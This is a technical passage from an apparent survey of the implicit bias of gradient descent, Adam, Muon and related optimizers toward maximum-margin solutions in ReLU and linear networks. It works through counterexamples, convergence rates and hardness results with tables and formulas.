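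These rates give little information about when the direction gets close to stationary. Lyu and Li prove that gradient flow passes through an approximately stationary point, with tolerance ε in the balance condition, before log‖θ‖ has grown by much more than 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the weights could grow by a factor of about e^100 first. Since ‖θ‖^L grows like log t, the logarithm of the time could be as large as e^(100L). This is only an upper bound, but it is far too weak to show that a real training run gets near a stationary direction.

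Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a small network that outputs max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂), trained on x = −1 with label −1 and x = +1 with label +1. Its robustness margin is the distance from the point where the prediction flips to the nearest training input, which is largest, at 1, when that point is 0. They proved that gradient descent with a step size of at most 0.5 approaches this optimum, and that for almost all starting points with a loss below 0.5, the gap between the margin and 1 shrinks like 1/log t and no faster.

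The cause is an imbalance that training never removes. Once each hidden unit responds to only one of the two inputs, the weight and the bias of a unit change by equal amounts, so w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ stay fixed. The prediction flips at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator converges to half the sum of the two fixed quantities, which is almost never zero, and the denominator grows only like log t.

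The equations have an exact solution for gradient flow. The next table shows this solution starting from w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.2 and zero biases, along with the normalized margin, whose maximum for this network is 1.

| Time t | Point where the prediction flips | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 28 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.960 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.085 | 0.990 |
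| 1 trillion | 0.045 | 0.997 |

The boundary starts in the best possible position, moves away while the normalized margin improves fastest, and then slowly returns. The two kinds of margin converge at different rates. Between t = 10⁶ and t = 10¹², the boundary's distance from 0 halves, while the gap in the normalized margin falls to a quarter, in proportion to 1/(log t)². The faster rate comes from the problem's symmetry, in which both examples end up with the same label × output.

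Nguyen and colleagues' three-point problem lacks this symmetry. Their formulas for the weights imply that, with a step size of 1, the normalized margin falls short of its maximum by a fraction of about 0.44/log t. It reaches 93% of the maximum after a thousand steps, 97% after a million and 98% after a trillion, much like the linear example with two points. The loss falls like 5/(ηt). Increasing the step size in proportion to |w| makes the loss fall faster by a factor of order log t and leads to the same direction.

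Schechtman and Schreuder prove rates for the loss and the length of the weights when SGD trains ReLU networks, but none for the direction of the weights. Smorodinsky and colleagues' result suggests that no general rate for the position of the decision boundary could be faster than 1/log t, since SGD with a full batch is gradient descent.

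## Proving that the stationary direction has a large margin

The stationary directions of a ReLU network can have different margins, so a proof has to show which one training reaches. That depends on the starting weights as well as the data.

### Half the maximum margin on two training examples

Vardi and colleagues take the inputs (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both with label +1, and the network

f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁·x) + v₂·max(0, w₂·x)

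A hidden unit is active on an input x when w·x > 0. Suppose unit 1 starts active on both inputs with v₁ > 0, and unit 2 starts inactive on both. Unit 2's output and gradient are then zero on both examples, so gradient flow never changes its weights, and unit 1 has to fit both examples alone.

Each example pushes w₁ in the direction of its input. The horizontal parts of the two pushes oppose each other, and the example with the smaller output pushes harder, so the horizontal part of w₁ never exceeds its starting size. The vertical parts add up, and the vertical part of w₁ grows without bound. Gradient flow keeps v₁² − ‖w₁‖² constant, so the ratio of v₁ to ‖w₁‖ approaches 1. Rescaled so that both outputs are 1, the final direction is w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, with zeros for unit 2. Its squared length is 4 + 4 = 8, so its normalized margin is 1/8 = 0.125.

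This direction is not even a local maximum of the margin. The weights w₁ = (0.005, 1.98), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (−0.141, 0) and v₂ = 0.141 also give outputs of 1 on both examples, with a smaller squared length of 7.96. The first-order conditions don't detect this improvement because a unit's output is a product of its own weights. When unit 2 is at zero, changing its weights by s changes the output only by order s², so the derivative is zero.

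Vardi and colleagues' proof needs only this nearby improvement. The following calculation of the best network is not in their paper. Each input has its own unit, whose weight vector w points in the direction of that input. The inputs are more than 90 degrees apart, so each unit is inactive on the other input. Both inputs have length 1.031, so a unit with ‖w‖ = v = c outputs 1.031c² on its own input. An output of 1 requires c² = 0.970, and the two units together have a squared length of 4 × 0.970 = 3.88.

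No network can reach the required outputs with a squared length below 3.88. A unit with ‖w‖ = |v| = c adds at most 1.031c² to the sum of the two outputs if it is active on one input, and at most 0.5c² if it is active on both. The outputs must sum to at least 2, so the values of c² must sum to at least 1.94, and the squared length is twice that sum. The maximum margin is therefore 1/3.88 = 0.258, and gradient flow reaches 48.5% of it.

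With inputs (1, t) and (−1, t), the same start gives a normalized margin of t/2. For t up to 1/√3 the maximum is √(1 + t²)/4, so the fraction reached is 2t/√(1 + t²):

| t | Angle between the inputs | Margin reached | Maximum margin | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.577 | 120° | 0.289 | 0.289 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 152° | 0.125 | 0.258 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 169° | 0.050 | 0.251 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 179° | 0.005 | 0.250 | 2% |

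The fraction tends to zero with t, so no theorem can guarantee a fixed fraction of the maximum margin for every data set and every initialization. When the inputs are less than 120 degrees apart, a single unit between them is the best solution, and this problem does not arise.

Vardi and colleagues show that the bad start has constant probability under standard random initialization, and that small changes to the inputs do not remove the effect. For t = 1/4, a random w is active on both inputs 7.8% of the time and inactive on both equally often, so a two-unit network has this bad start about 0.6% of the time. SGD can't reactivate unit 2 either, because a unit that is inactive on both inputs has a zero gradient on every batch.

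Extra width makes this failure rare. A random unit has a 42% chance of starting with a positive output weight and being active on exactly one of the inputs, and under gradient flow such a unit keeps growing along that input. The chance that a network has no such unit is 0.4% with ten units and about 10^(−24) with a hundred.

### Which architectures escape the problem

Vardi and colleagues asked the same question about several other architectures trained by gradient flow. Fully connected linear networks of any depth always reach the maximum margin once the summed loss has fallen below 1. Gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared Frobenius norms of neighbouring layers constant, so the ratio of these norms tends to 1 as the weights grow. Each layer also tends to a rank-one matrix aligned with its neighbours. Ji and Telgarsky had shown that the product of the layers converges in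 direction to the maximum-margin linear predictor. Equal, aligned layers represent that predictor with the smallest possible weight norm, so no other weights reach a larger normalized margin.

The maximum-margin guarantee can fail when a network is missing some connections. Consider a diagonal network that computes a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, trained on the single input (1, 2) with label +1. If it starts at a = b = (1, 0), the weights for the second coordinate stay at zero, and an output of 1 requires weights with squared length 2. Using only the second coordinate would require a squared length of 1, so the network reaches half of the maximum margin. This example depends on weights that start at exactly zero, which almost never happens with a random start. Vardi and colleagues also prove that a two-layer linear network without shared weights reaches the maximum margin if no hidden unit ends with zero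 weights. The proof replaces each unit by the product u = v·w and minimizes the sum of the lengths ‖u‖. This problem is convex, so its stationary points are global minima, and the original stationarity conditions carry over to it as long as no u is zero.

For ReLU networks, having all weights nonzero does not guarantee that gradient flow reaches the maximum margin. In one example, the inputs are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), all with label +1, and each of four units starts out pointing at a different input. The units keep these directions during training, and the weights need a squared length of 8 to give every input a margin of 1. If every unit turned by 45 degrees, each would be active on two neighbouring inputs, and a squared length of 5.66 would be enough. Gradient flow therefore reaches only 71% of the maximum margin, even though all units are in use.

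In the final direction of this example, every unit has two inputs on its kink. If no unit ends with an input on its kink, a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights does reach a local maximum of the margin, though not always a global one. This is because small changes to the weights then leave each unit active on the same examples, so the network behaves locally like a linear one.

Gradient flow can fail to reach even a local maximum of the margin in networks with shared weights, such as convolutional networks, and in networks with three or more layers and missing connections. This can happen even when no unit has an input at its kink, and both failures occur in linear networks too. In the three-layer example, the input is (1, 1) and every weight starts at 1. By symmetry, the weights stay split evenly between the two coordinates, which gives 71% of the margin that one coordinate alone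 would give. An exact tie like this has probability zero under a random start, and Vardi and colleagues say that they give a probability of failure only for their two-unit ReLU example.

A weaker property provably holds for more networks. In linear networks of any depth, even with missing or shared weights, each layer of the final direction is the best possible given the other layers, so any improvement must change at least two layers at once. In ReLU networks, each layer is a local optimum given the others, again provided that no unit has an input on its kink.

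### Early alignment of the hidden units

In these examples the result depends on which inputs each unit is active on, and training often settles this early. Suppose that all the weights start very small. The outputs are then close to zero, and the logistic loss weights every example equally, by 1/2. Under gradient flow on the average loss over n examples, a ReLU unit with input weights w and output weight v follows

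dw/dt = v·g and dv/dt = w·g

where g is 1/(2n) times the sum of label × input over the examples on which the unit is active. While that set of examples stays the same, g is fixed. The sum of v and the component of w along g then grows exponentially at rate ‖g‖, their difference decays at the same rate, and the rest of w does not change. So w turns towards g if the sum starts positive and towards −g if it starts negative. It does this while the weights are still tiny, before the network has fitted anything.

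In the two-input example, g points along (0, 1) for a unit that is active on both inputs, and along (1, 1/4) for a unit that is active only on the input (1, 1/4). Whether a unit ends up pointing between the inputs or along one of them therefore depends on which inputs it is active on at the start.

In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used early alignment to prove that gradient flow on the logistic loss converges to the maximum margin if the initial weights are small enough, whatever the width of the network. The network has two layers and uses the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a factor α between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero. The training data must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that whenever x is a training input, −x is one too, with the opposite label. Under these conditions, the resulting classifier is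 the linear support vector machine.

Symmetry makes the maximum-margin network linear. One can replace each unit with two smaller copies, one with the signs of all its weights reversed, without changing the total squared length of the weights. The new network's margin on x is the average of the old margins on x and −x, so the smallest margin can't fall. Each pair of copies computes a multiple of w·x, where w is the original unit's input weight vector, so the new network is linear.

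Symmetry also makes g the same for every unit, because the inputs x and −x together contribute (1 + α)·x to the sum whatever the sign of w·x (taking x as the one with label +1). All units therefore align with the average of label × input, pointing along it or against it according to the sign of their output weights. The wide network then evolves like a network with two units, and its direction turns from this average to the maximum-margin direction as training continues.

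The small initialization matters here because some symmetric data sets also have stationary directions with nonlinear boundaries and smaller margins. But the bias towards linear classifiers can also be harmful. Lyu and colleagues prove that adding three points to any linearly separable data set can make gradient flow converge to a linear classifier whose margin is below the maximum.

### Data on which every stationary direction is good

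A data set is orthogonally separable if inputs with the same label have positive inner products and inputs with different labels have negative ones. Phuong and Lampert proved that gradient flow on such data, in two-layer ReLU networks with small initial weights, converges to the maximum margin. Lyu and colleagues add that every stationary direction in this setting has the maximum margin, so it does not matter which one training reaches.

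By the stationarity conditions, the input weights of a unit with a positive output weight are a combination of training inputs, with positive coefficients for inputs labeled +1 and negative coefficients for those labeled −1. On orthogonally separable data, such a unit is active on every positive example and inactive on every negative one. All units with positive output weights therefore point in the same direction, which is the solution to a linear maximum-margin problem on the positive examples alone. Likewise, all units with negative output weights point in the direction that solves the corresponding problem on the negative examples.

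On such data, Schechtman and Schreuder's theorem implies that SGD reaches the maximum margin too, if their assumption of a positive margin holds and the software uses valid subgradients at the kinks.

Few real data sets meet this condition. Raw images have nonnegative pixel values, so two images never have a negative inner product. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) uses the same kind of data to study neural collapse, in which the hidden representations of all examples in a class converge to one point. It shows that the implicit bias of gradient flow helps produce the collapse, and it leaves weaker data assumptions and deeper networks to future work.

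### Getting to separation in the first place

Most of these theorems start once the loss is already low, but a few proofs also cover earlier training. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Brutzkus and colleagues that SGD on two-layer leaky ReLU networks fits any linearly separable training set in a finite number of steps. That proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero for examples with a large enough output, so it shows that the network separates the data but not that the margin grows.

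Nguyen and colleagues follow gradient descent with finite steps from before the network separates the data to the maximum margin, for their three points and the network max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g. If b starts above |w|, both units are active on all three inputs, the terms in w cancel, and the network outputs the constant 2b + g. Two of the labels are +1 and one is −1, so the constant output with the lowest loss is log 2. If the output starts above log 2, b and g both fall, b twice as fast as g, while w doesn't change because its gradient is zero.

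The outcome depends on which happens first. If b falls to |w| while the output is still above log 2, the two units start to respond differently to the inputs, and the network can learn. The condition for this is

g₀ − b₀/2 + 5|w₀|/2 > log 2 ≈ 0.693

where the subscript marks starting values. For w₀ = 0.5, b₀ = 1 and g₀ = 0, the left side is 0.75, and with a step size of up to 0.25 gradient descent provably goes on to the maximum-margin direction. With g₀ = −0.1 the left side is 0.65. With small steps the output then reaches log 2 while b is still 0.517, the gradient vanishes, and training stalls at a loss of 1.91. A change of 0.1 in one weight decides between the maximum margin and no learning at all.

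### Networks with units in every direction

Wide networks avoid the bad start in the two-input example because each useful direction is likely to have some unit starting near it. In a two-layer network, gradient flow also makes the better-placed units grow faster. A unit's score here is the average of its label × output over the training examples, weighted by the loss's weights on the examples and divided by the unit's squared length. The ratio of two units' squared lengths changes exponentially, at a rate proportional to the difference between their scores. If the weights on the examples converged, the units with the highest score would dominate.

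*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) proves a maximum-margin result for infinitely wide networks, which it describes by a distribution over units rather than a list of weights. The result assumes that the starting distribution covers every direction, and that the distribution of directions and the relative weights the loss gives to the examples both converge. The limit then has the maximum margin over all two-layer networks of any width. For finite networks, the normalized margin tends to the same maximum as both the width and the training time go to infinity.

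Nobody had proved the two convergence assumptions in this setting when the paper appeared. Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, notes that the assumption about the weights on the examples was open in general even for linear predictors. The theorem also requires smooth units, such as the squared ReLU. For the plain ReLU, Chizat and Bach have a partial result for training on the whole data distribution instead of a finite sample, under an extra assumption that they call arguably too strong. The theorem gives no rate for the width or the time.

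They do prove a convergence rate for a simpler model, where training changes only the length of each unit and never its direction. After t steps of gradient ascent on the logarithm of the inverse loss, with suitably decreasing step sizes, the margin is within about log(t)/√t of the best that the fixed directions allow. Plain gradient descent is much slower, with a gap that shrinks like 1/log t. But the number of random directions needed to approximate a good network can grow exponentially with the input dimension, so the simpler model may have to be extremely wide.

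In Telgarsky's version of the fixed-direction model, gradient flow on the exponential loss reaches a margin of at least γ/4, where γ is the best margin of a network whose units have unit-length input weights and whose output weights have absolute values summing to 1. This is half the maximum margin, which is γ/2 when normalized by squared weights. The guarantee requires a width of 2·(4/γ)^d·ln(r/δ), which grows exponentially with the input dimension d. Here r is the number of units in the comparison network and δ is the failure probability.

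One test problem is 2-sparse parity, where each input has d coordinates of ±1/√d and the label is the sign of the product of two of them. It resembles the example with many irrelevant coordinates in Wei and colleagues' paper, and γ is at least 1/√(8d). With d = 20 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 10^35 hidden units. In Telgarsky's experiments with d = 20 and 64 examples, the units rotated less in a network of width 256 than in one of width 16. This gives some support for ignoring rotation, but no one has proved this result for units that can rotate freely.

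A large margin can lower test error. Chizat and Bach consider data whose two classes stay well apart after projection onto some r-dimensional subspace. For the maximum-margin network, their bound on test error depends on the ratio of the input size to the distance between the classes, raised to a power of about (r + 3)/2. If training changes only the output layer, the result is a kernel support vector machine, and r in the bound is replaced by the full input dimension d. For 15-dimensional inputs with a two-dimensional structure, the exponent is about 2.5 for the maximum-margin network and 9 for the support vector machine.

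### A guaranteed margin at finite width

Telgarsky's main theorems avoid infinite or exponential width by proving a weaker guarantee. For small changes to the weights from their random initialization, a network's output is approximately linear in the changes, with its gradient at initialization as the features. The NTK margin, denoted γ below, is the margin of the best linear predictor on these features in the limit of infinite width, with a bound on how far each unit may move. It is named after the neural tangent kernel that the features define.

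If the network has two ReLU layers with m hidden units and a standard random start, and

m ≥ (640·ln(n/δ)/γ)²

then with probability at least 1 − 15δ gradient flow separates the n training examples and reaches a normalized margin of at least γ²/4096, which it keeps from then on. The proof first follows the training loss, which is at most 1/(5t) at time t, until it is low enough for every example to be correct. From there it bounds from below how steeply the smoothed margin rises and how far the weights travel, and multiplies the two. After that, Lyu and Li's monotonicity result holds the margin up.

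The guarantee contains γ² instead of γ because standard initialization gives the hidden weights a much larger norm than the output weights. When the proof establishes the margin, one can divide the output weights by √γ and multiply the hidden weights by √γ. This leaves every output unchanged and improves the guarantee to γ/4096.

Telgarsky describes this as the first general guarantee of a margin that is not arbitrarily small, and it rules out some bad stationary directions. Telgarsky constructs data much like Vardi and colleagues' example, with two narrow groups of inputs at least 135 degrees apart, all labelled +1, plus one extra point. On this data, a single linear predictor is a stationary direction with a small positive margin, but any sufficiently wide network trained by gradient flow ends with a larger margin.

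The guaranteed margin is still far below the maximum. On data that a linear predictor separates with margin s, γ is at least s/32, and a two-layer ReLU network can reach a normalized margin of at least s/4. With γ = s/32, the theorem guarantees s/131,072 after rebalancing, at most about 0.003% of the maximum. On 2-sparse parity, γ shrinks like 1/d while the maximum margin shrinks like 1/√d, so even with perfect constants the guaranteed share of the maximum would tend to zero as d grows. In the settings of Glasgow and colleagues, even a constant share would not be enough.

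For SGD, Telgarsky proves low test error without proving any margin. SGD uses one fresh example per step, the logistic loss and a step size of at most γ²/6400, and the width must be at least (64·ln(t/δ)/γ)². With probability at least 1 − 7δ, at least one of the first t weight vectors then has a test error of at most

8·ln(1/δ)/t + 2560/(γ²t)

The argument is based on the analysis of the perceptron, a linear classifier from the 1950s. Because the linearization has a positive margin, one direction of weight change raises label × output on every example. Each step moves the weights along that direction by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss on the current example. The weights provably stay within a bounded distance of the start, so the sum of the slopes is bounded. A misclassified example has a slope of at least 1/2, so SGD can make only a limited number of mistakes. Mistakes on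 fresh examples directly measure test error.

This proof only requires SGD to make few mistakes during training and doesn't depend on the margin of the trained network. The guarantee holds even though a single step can take the weights outside the region where the linearization is accurate.

For 2-sparse parity with d = 20, Telgarsky's lower bound on γ is 0.001. A test error of 10% then takes about 26 billion examples and, at δ = 0.01, over three trillion hidden units, although only about a million different inputs exist. The growth rate is more informative than these totals. The number of examples grows like d², as it does for the kernel method in Wei and colleagues' example. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Glasgow that SGD with batches on a ReLU network learns this kind of problem (also called XOR) from a nearly optimal number of examples. So SGD can beat the kernel rate, but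 this guarantee also covers only the number of examples, not the margin.

### What computational hardness rules out

No proof can show that training reaches a near-maximum margin on every data set in polynomial time, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* (Wang and Pilanci, 2023) considers two-layer ReLU networks whose label × output is at least 1 on every example. It proves that finding weights whose squared norm is within about 0.6% of the minimum for such networks is NP-hard. When the smallest label × output is 1, the normalized margin of a two-layer network is 1 divided by its squared norm, so reaching about 99.4% of the maximum margin is also NP-hard.

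The proof uses Max-Cut, the problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups to maximize the total weight of the edges between them. A unit similarly splits the training set into the examples on which it is active and the rest, and the number of splits to compare can be exponential in the number of examples. All labels are +1 in the hard cases, so the difficulty lies in choosing which inputs should share a unit, not in separating two classes. The same choice decided the two-input example, where one unit could serve both inputs or each input could have its own.

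If P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can reach 99.4% of the maximum margin on every data set. The same limit applies to SGD, which uses random numbers, under the slightly stronger and equally standard assumption that randomness does not make NP-hard problems easy. Chizat and Bach's theorem is consistent with this limit because it assumes infinite width and unlimited time. The theorems for symmetric or orthogonally separable data are also consistent with it because they cover only special data sets.

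The same paper also identifies easier cases. On orthogonally separable data, finding the exact maximum margin reduces to two linear problems, one per class, and two hidden units suffice. If inputs with different labels merely have inner products of zero or less, a randomized polynomial-time algorithm finds weights whose squared length is at most 25.3% above the minimum, which gives at least 80% of the maximum margin. This condition holds trivially when all labels are equal, as in Vardi and colleagues' example. On that example, Wang and Pilanci's algorithm gets at least 80% of the maximum margin however small t is, while gradient flow from the bad start gets 2% at t = 0.01. Computational hardness therefore doesn't explain why gradient flow fails on those two points.

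Random data also appear to be easier than the worst case. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) shows that if the input dimension grows with the number of examples n, a convex program with on the order of log n randomly sampled activity patterns comes within a constant factor of the optimum of a relaxed problem.

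## Covering the optimizers and networks in use

Most of the theorems so far concern plain gradient methods on homogeneous networks. Practitioners more often use Adam or Muon, with small batches, weight decay and large steps, on networks with biases, skip connections and normalization layers. A proof that covers these settings has to reconsider which margin to use, because the optimizer affects which margin grows.

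### Steepest descent and its margins

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most, to first order, among all steps of the same Euclidean length. Steepest descent does the same for any norm, meaning any consistent way of measuring the size of a step. Suppose the negative gradient is (2, 1). If the size of a step is its largest absolute coordinate, both coordinates can move by the full amount, so the best step of size 1 is (1, 1), which is sign gradient descent. If the size is the sum of the absolute coordinates, the best step of size 1 moves only the steepest coordinate, which gives (1, 0) and is called coordinate descent.

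The choice affects predictions. Take a linear predictor that starts at zero and a single training input (2, 1) with label +1. The negative gradient always points along (2, 1), so each method keeps its direction forever:

| Method | Norm | Direction of the weights | Output on the new input (−2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Sign gradient descent | Largest coordinate | (1, 1) | +1 |
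| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute coordinates | (1, 0) | −2 |

All three fit the training example, and each has the maximum margin for its own norm. Gradient descent and sign gradient descent still give the new input different labels.

Tsilivis and colleagues proved the corresponding result for homogeneous networks of degree L, with infinitely small steps. The margin is now the smallest value of label × output over the training examples, divided by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the size of the weights in the optimizer's norm. Once the summed exponential loss is below 1, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. Every limit point of the weights' direction is a stationary direction for this margin.

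Tsilivis and colleagues' proof that the margin rises is simpler than Lyu and Li's original one, which splits each change in the weights into a change of length and a change of direction. Because that split works only for the Euclidean norm, the newer proof instead uses the inequality θ·g ≤ ‖θ‖ · ‖g‖*, which generalizes Cauchy-Schwarz. Here g is the negative gradient, and the dual norm ‖g‖* is the largest inner product that g has with any vector of size 1. Steepest flow moves at speed ‖g‖* in its own norm, so the terms cancel as they do for gradient flow. They do not cancel for other norms, so the theorem does not rule out a fall in margins measured in those norms. To prove stationarity, Tsilivis and colleagues work with the limit points directly, whereas Lyu and Li use a sequence of approximately stationary points.

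These margins are not equally useful in a bound. A vector of p weights can be √p times as long as its largest coordinate, so a largest-coordinate margin of γ guarantees a Euclidean normalized margin of only γ / p^(L/2). With a million weights and L = 3 layers, that is γ divided by a billion. Muon's margin is more useful. Muon applies steepest descent in the spectral norm to each weight matrix and adds momentum, a running average of past gradients. Its margin is normalized by the largest of the layers' spectral norms, raised to the power L. The product of the L spectral norms is at most that large, so Muon's margin is a lower bound on the margin divided by the product. Bartlett and colleagues' bound uses that ratio, together with a correction factor.

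Raising the margin in an optimizer's own norm also does not necessarily improve test accuracy. Tsilivis and colleagues generated labels with a sparse two-layer network and trained wider networks on them. Each method reached the largest margin in its own norm. In some runs they used gradient descent until training accuracy was perfect, then switched to another method. Switching to coordinate descent, which suits sparse problems, improved test accuracy only marginally, while using it from the start helped much more. They concluded that the early phase of training is important.

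### Adam and the learning-rate schedule

For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. It moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. If the gradient changes little over the span of these averages, the ratio is close to +1 or −1, and Adam acts like sign gradient descent.

In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi turned this into a theorem. Adam's limiting direction is stationary for the largest-coordinate margin, and Muon's is stationary for the spectral one. The theorem has these conditions:

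- The network is homogeneous and smooth, which allows squared ReLUs but not plain ones.
- Training runs in continuous time on the full training set.
- The learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), though slowly enough for its sum over time to be infinite.
- The direction of the weights converges, and its margin is positive.
- Adam omits the small stability constant that software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

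Many practitioners use Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for everything else. The theorem covers this mixture too, and the norm then depends on both learning rates. If Adam's rate is a tenth of Muon's, the spectral norms are weighted a tenth as much as the coordinates that Adam trains.

The experiments agree with the theorem. Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits with a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8). Normalized gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and momentum sign descent the largest coordinate margins. The same held for plain ReLU networks. The theorem extends to ReLU networks if each hidden unit eventually stops switching on and off for each training example, but the units did not appear to settle in this way in the experiments.

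Real schedules often keep the learning rate constant or lower it slowly. Gronich and Vardi found in *Watch Your Step* that Adam can then behave quite differently. For a learning rate proportional to t^α, two thresholds matter:

| Layers L | Largest-coordinate margin proved when α is below | No fixed margin when α is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.67 | −0.17 |
| 10 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

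A constant learning rate has α = 0, so it lies above the upper threshold for any network with more than two layers. Between the thresholds, the largest-coordinate result holds if the gradient's direction converges and none of its coordinates vanish. It is not known whether the result holds without these assumptions.

A rough calculation explains the upper threshold, 1/L − 1/2. Adam's average of squared gradients can shrink by at most a factor of β₂ per step, so its square root can shrink by at most √β₂. Above the lower threshold, the loss eventually shrinks at this same rate whatever the schedule. With the common value β₂ = 0.999, it falls tenfold about every 4,600 steps. The outputs then grow in proportion to t and the weights in proportion to t^(1/L), so each step moves the weights by about t^(1/L − 1). Dividing by the learning rate t^α gives Adam's ratio, which shrinks like t^(1/L − 1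 − α).

The square of this ratio measures how much new gradients add to the running average, relative to its current size. If the sum of these squares over time is infinite, new gradients eventually outweigh old ones. If it is finite, which happens when α > 1/L − 1/2, the early gradients' share of the average never shrinks to zero. The relative sizes of the denominators then stop changing, and Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum and a fixed multiplier for each weight.

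The resulting direction is stationary for a weighted Euclidean margin, in which weights that have had large gradients count more. The weighting depends on the run. For a linear network with one unit per layer and two training examples, Gronich and Vardi showed that changing only the starting weights can move the final direction continuously across a region. They also proved that in deep linear networks of any width, no fixed norm describes the bias for all data sets and starting points. A proof about Adam therefore has to specify the schedule before identifying a margin.

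In their experiments with three-layer ReLU networks, the schedule t^(−0.7) gave the largest coordinate margin, while the constant schedule and t^(−0.1) gave small margins that shrank during training. These runs omitted Adam's stability constant. With the usual value of 10^(−8), the stability constant eventually dominates the denominator, so Adam turns into ordinary gradient descent with momentum and the Euclidean margin rises. Tsilivis and colleagues saw this change only after the loss had fallen below 10^(−7), so a typical run may end before it happens.

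### Small batches and normalized steps

When plain SGD trains a linear predictor on separable data, the batch noise shrinks with the gradient, so the predictor reaches the maximum margin with any batch size if the steps are small enough. Sign descent, normalized gradient descent and Muon fix the size of each step, so their batch noise doesn't shrink with the gradient. In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou analyze how this affects linear classifiers with two or more classes, reshuffling the data before each epoch and letting the learning rate decay to zero.

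Their counterexample needs only two training inputs, for instance (1, −0.5) in class 1 and (0.5, −1) in class 2, with one example per batch. Let d be the weights for class 1 minus the weights for class 2, so the classifier chooses class 1 when d·x > 0. Both inputs have the signs (+, −), so sign descent adds a multiple of (1, −1) to d after the first input and subtracts a multiple of (1, −1) after the second. If training starts at zero, d always has the form c·(1, −1), and d·x equals 1.5c for both inputs. The classifier therefore always puts them in the same class, whatever the step sizes or the order of the examples.

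Plain SGD adds multiples of the inputs themselves, (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Their sum, (0.5, 0.5), classifies both correctly. Full-batch sign descent also succeeds, because it adds the gradients before taking the sign. Without momentum, the worst-case guarantee holds only for full batches.

Momentum helps because the differences between the batch gradients and the full gradient cancel over an epoch if the weights barely move. A long enough average therefore approximates the full gradient. In the June 2026 version of the paper, the guaranteed margin in the limit is

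γ − 2(1 − β)·m·(m² − 1)·R

where γ is the maximum margin in the optimizer's norm, β the momentum parameter and m the number of batches per epoch. R bounds the sum of the absolute coordinates of any input. With m = 10, the subtracted term is 1,980·(1 − β)·R. If γ/R = 0.1, the guarantee is positive only when 1 − β is below 0.1/1,980, so β must exceed about 0.99995.

| Batches per epoch | β needed for a positive guarantee at γ/R = 0.1 |
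|---|---|
| 2 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |
| 100 | 0.99999995 |

With ten batches, the average then covers about 20,000 steps, or 2,000 epochs. Guaranteeing 90% of the maximum margin requires averaging over ten times as many steps. At the usual setting of β = 0.9, the subtracted term is 1,980 times γ.

The condition is sufficient but probably far from necessary. Li, Tang and Zou tested normalized gradient descent on 200 synthetic examples in batches of 20, which is also ten batches per epoch. It missed the maximum margin without momentum, came closer with momentum β = 0.5, and converged to the maximum margin with β = 0.99.

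Variance reduction removes the gap. At the start of each epoch, the method stores the weights and computes the full gradient at them. At each later step, it takes the batch gradient at the current weights, subtracts the same batch's gradient at the stored weights, and adds the stored full gradient, so the batch noise mostly cancels. Li, Tang and Zou proved that the direction of the weights then reaches the exact maximum margin for any batch size, with or without momentum, although their bound on the time is worse. When the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the bound contains the factor m^2.5, where m is the number of batches. For ten batches, this factor is about 316.

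Li, Tang and Zou prove that normalized SGD with single-example batches and no momentum can converge to a solution that does not maximize the margin. Their proof covers data in which every input points along the axis of its own class. The limit depends on how many examples each class has, not on which examples are hard. For two classes with 90 and 10 examples and inputs of length 1, their formula gives the larger class nine times the margin of the smaller one, and the smallest margin is about 16% of the maximum.

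### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss, which stops the weights from growing forever. A rough formula shows why, as Wei and colleagues proved, the global minimum approaches the maximum margin as λ goes to zero. Along a direction with normalized margin g, the penalized loss is about

e^(−g‖θ‖^L) + λ‖θ‖²

A larger g makes the first term small at a shorter length, so it lowers the best achievable total.

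The two-point example of Vardi and colleagues has a good direction with margin 0.258 and a bad one with margin 0.125. For λ = 10^(−6), the lowest total of loss and penalty is about 0.000052 along the good direction and 0.000102 along the bad one. The penalty makes the good direction clearly better, but gradient descent still won't find it from the bad start. Weight decay shrinks the weights of the inactive second unit without changing their direction, so the first unit goes on fitting both points alone.

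Wei and colleagues prove that a modified method reaches the global minimum of the penalized loss in infinitely wide two-layer networks with smooth units. The method continually replaces a tiny fraction of the hidden units with random new ones. This would repair the bad start, because some new units would be active on just one input. The training time is polynomial in the input dimension and the required accuracy. But the replaced fraction is exponentially small in the dimension, so a finite network would need exponentially many units for that fraction to equal one unit.

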